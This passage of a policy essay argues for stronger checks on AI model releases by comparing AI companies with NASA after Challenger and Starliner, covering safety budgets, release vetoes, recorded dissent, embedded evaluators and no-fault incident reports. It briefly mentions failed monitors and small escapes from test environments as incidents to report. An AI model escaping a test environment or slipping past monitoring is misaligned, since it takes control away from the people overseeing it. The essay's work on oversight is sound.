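Separate funding is difficult because nearly all of an AI company's money comes from investors or from selling access to models. The board could still set the safety budget several years in advance and require its approval to dismiss the safety chief. Testers would also need a guaranteed share of computing power, since a product team that controls the computers could delay a test without refusing it. A lack of such protection weakened the safety office NASA created after Challenger.

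Barkett and colleagues recommend going further than NASA did. They want safety staff to be able to delay or halt a release without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship. Griffin's objection applies here, because a safety chief who can block anything for any reason is in effect the chief executive. A narrower power would avoid this if the safety chief could stop a release only on stated technical grounds, and only the board could lift the stop, with written reasons. The board also cares about revenue, but it would at least have to take responsibility for the risk openly.

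A rule on dissent is the easiest reform to copy. Scolese and O'Connor each needed only a few words to record their dissent on a form that the administrator had to act on. An AI company could put a space for objections on every release recommendation and forbid the person who writes the summary from editing the objections. Anthropic came close to this when it sent its chief executive an internal critique along with the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Barkett and colleagues would also require a written answer to each objection. That would have been useful at OpenAI, where employees who warned about poor monitoring reportedly got a reply about the release date instead of the monitoring.

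Barkett and colleagues suggest two further habits. Before a release, staff would imagine that it had ended in disaster and write down the decisions that could have led there. Each new model would also need its own evidence of safety, with earlier releases counting as "precedent rather than proof". The second habit would have ruled out much of NASA's reasoning about foam. Both could still become paperwork exercises, and they warn that new rules alone are unlikely to be enough, because organizations can drift toward failure while following their rules.

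### Who can stop a release?

AI companies and governments promised several outside checks in 2026, but most of them can only produce information. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a voluntary agreement. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Illinois has a law on audits.

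| Check | What it adds | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board safety committee | A review above the chief executive | Yes, it can delay one |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | A second person in the decision | Shares the decision with the chief executive |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with inside information | No |
| Audits, as in Illinois | An outside examination of the company | Not through the audit alone |
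| White House accord | A promise of controls, an auditor and a committee | Only if a company gives its committee that power |

At AI companies, the checks that can stop a release are internal, and the independent ones can only report. NASA's technical authorities had a status between these two. They worked for the agency but not for the program, and although they couldn't stop a launch, the administrator had to overrule them by name if they objected. An embedded evaluator could have the same status without any new law. The company would ask the evaluator to sign each release document or explain in writing why not, and would publish the answer with the system card. The chief executive could still release the model over an objection, but couldn't claim that everyone had agreed.

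Reporting can still help. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey, for example, prompted a correction. Barkett and colleagues point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents independently and publishes its findings in full. The board can recommend changes but can't ground an airliner, and its authority depends partly on another agency that can. Barkett and colleagues also want evaluators whose access and funding don't depend on the companies they test. NASA's experience with Starliner supports the point about access, because NASA paid billions of dollars as the customer and still did not see enough of the design.

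The proposed anonymous, no-fault incident reports would address an earlier stage. Pilots and other aviation workers already file such reports, and analysts search them for patterns. AI staff could report a failed monitor or a small escape from a test environment in the same way, before it led to a breach. An outside body that received reports from several companies might notice a pattern in incidents that each company had dismissed as one-offs.

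### What stronger checks would cost

A safety chief who can stop releases will sometimes stop safe ones. Suppose that 2 of 100 planned releases would end in disaster, and that the safety chief stops 90 percent of the dangerous releases and 10 percent of the safe ones. On average, the chief would stop 1.8 dangerous releases and 9.8 safe ones, so about five of every six stops would be false alarms.

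These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical when disasters are rare. If a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the stops are worthwhile because they prevent harm equal to 1,800 delays while causing only 11.6. But colleagues notice late products more easily than prevented disasters. After a few false alarms, they may press for a safety chief who is easier to satisfy, which is another reason to let only the board dismiss the safety chief.

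More discussion also takes time. DeLoach said the Starliner decision took so long partly because he worked to make sure dissenters could be heard. Technical teams on that mission complained that they had too little time to study the data, and people went to every meeting in case it was the important one. A clear agenda, a deadline for objections and a named person to decide would have saved time without silencing anyone.

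Competition is a bigger problem for AI companies. If a rival's model would cause four-fifths of the harm anyway, the stops in the example prevent harm equal to 360 delays, which is still 31 times the harm from the delays they cause. If a disaster were only 20 times as bad as a delay, the stops would prevent harm equal to 7.2 delays, less than they cause. The argument about rivals therefore matters most when the danger is modest, unless falling behind is much worse than an ordinary delay, as Anthropic thinks it can be.

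The shuttle had no such rival, and with Starliner, competition made caution easier. Boeing stood to lose money and reputation if its capsule came home empty, but NASA made the decision and could fly the astronauts home with SpaceX instead. An AI company that holds back a model bears the losses, as Boeing did, but also has to make the decision, as NASA did. A large customer, such as a government, could take over part of NASA's role by refusing to use a model until independent testers had approved it. The developer could still sell the model to everyone else, so only a rule that also covered its competitors would remove the commercial disadvantage of waiting.
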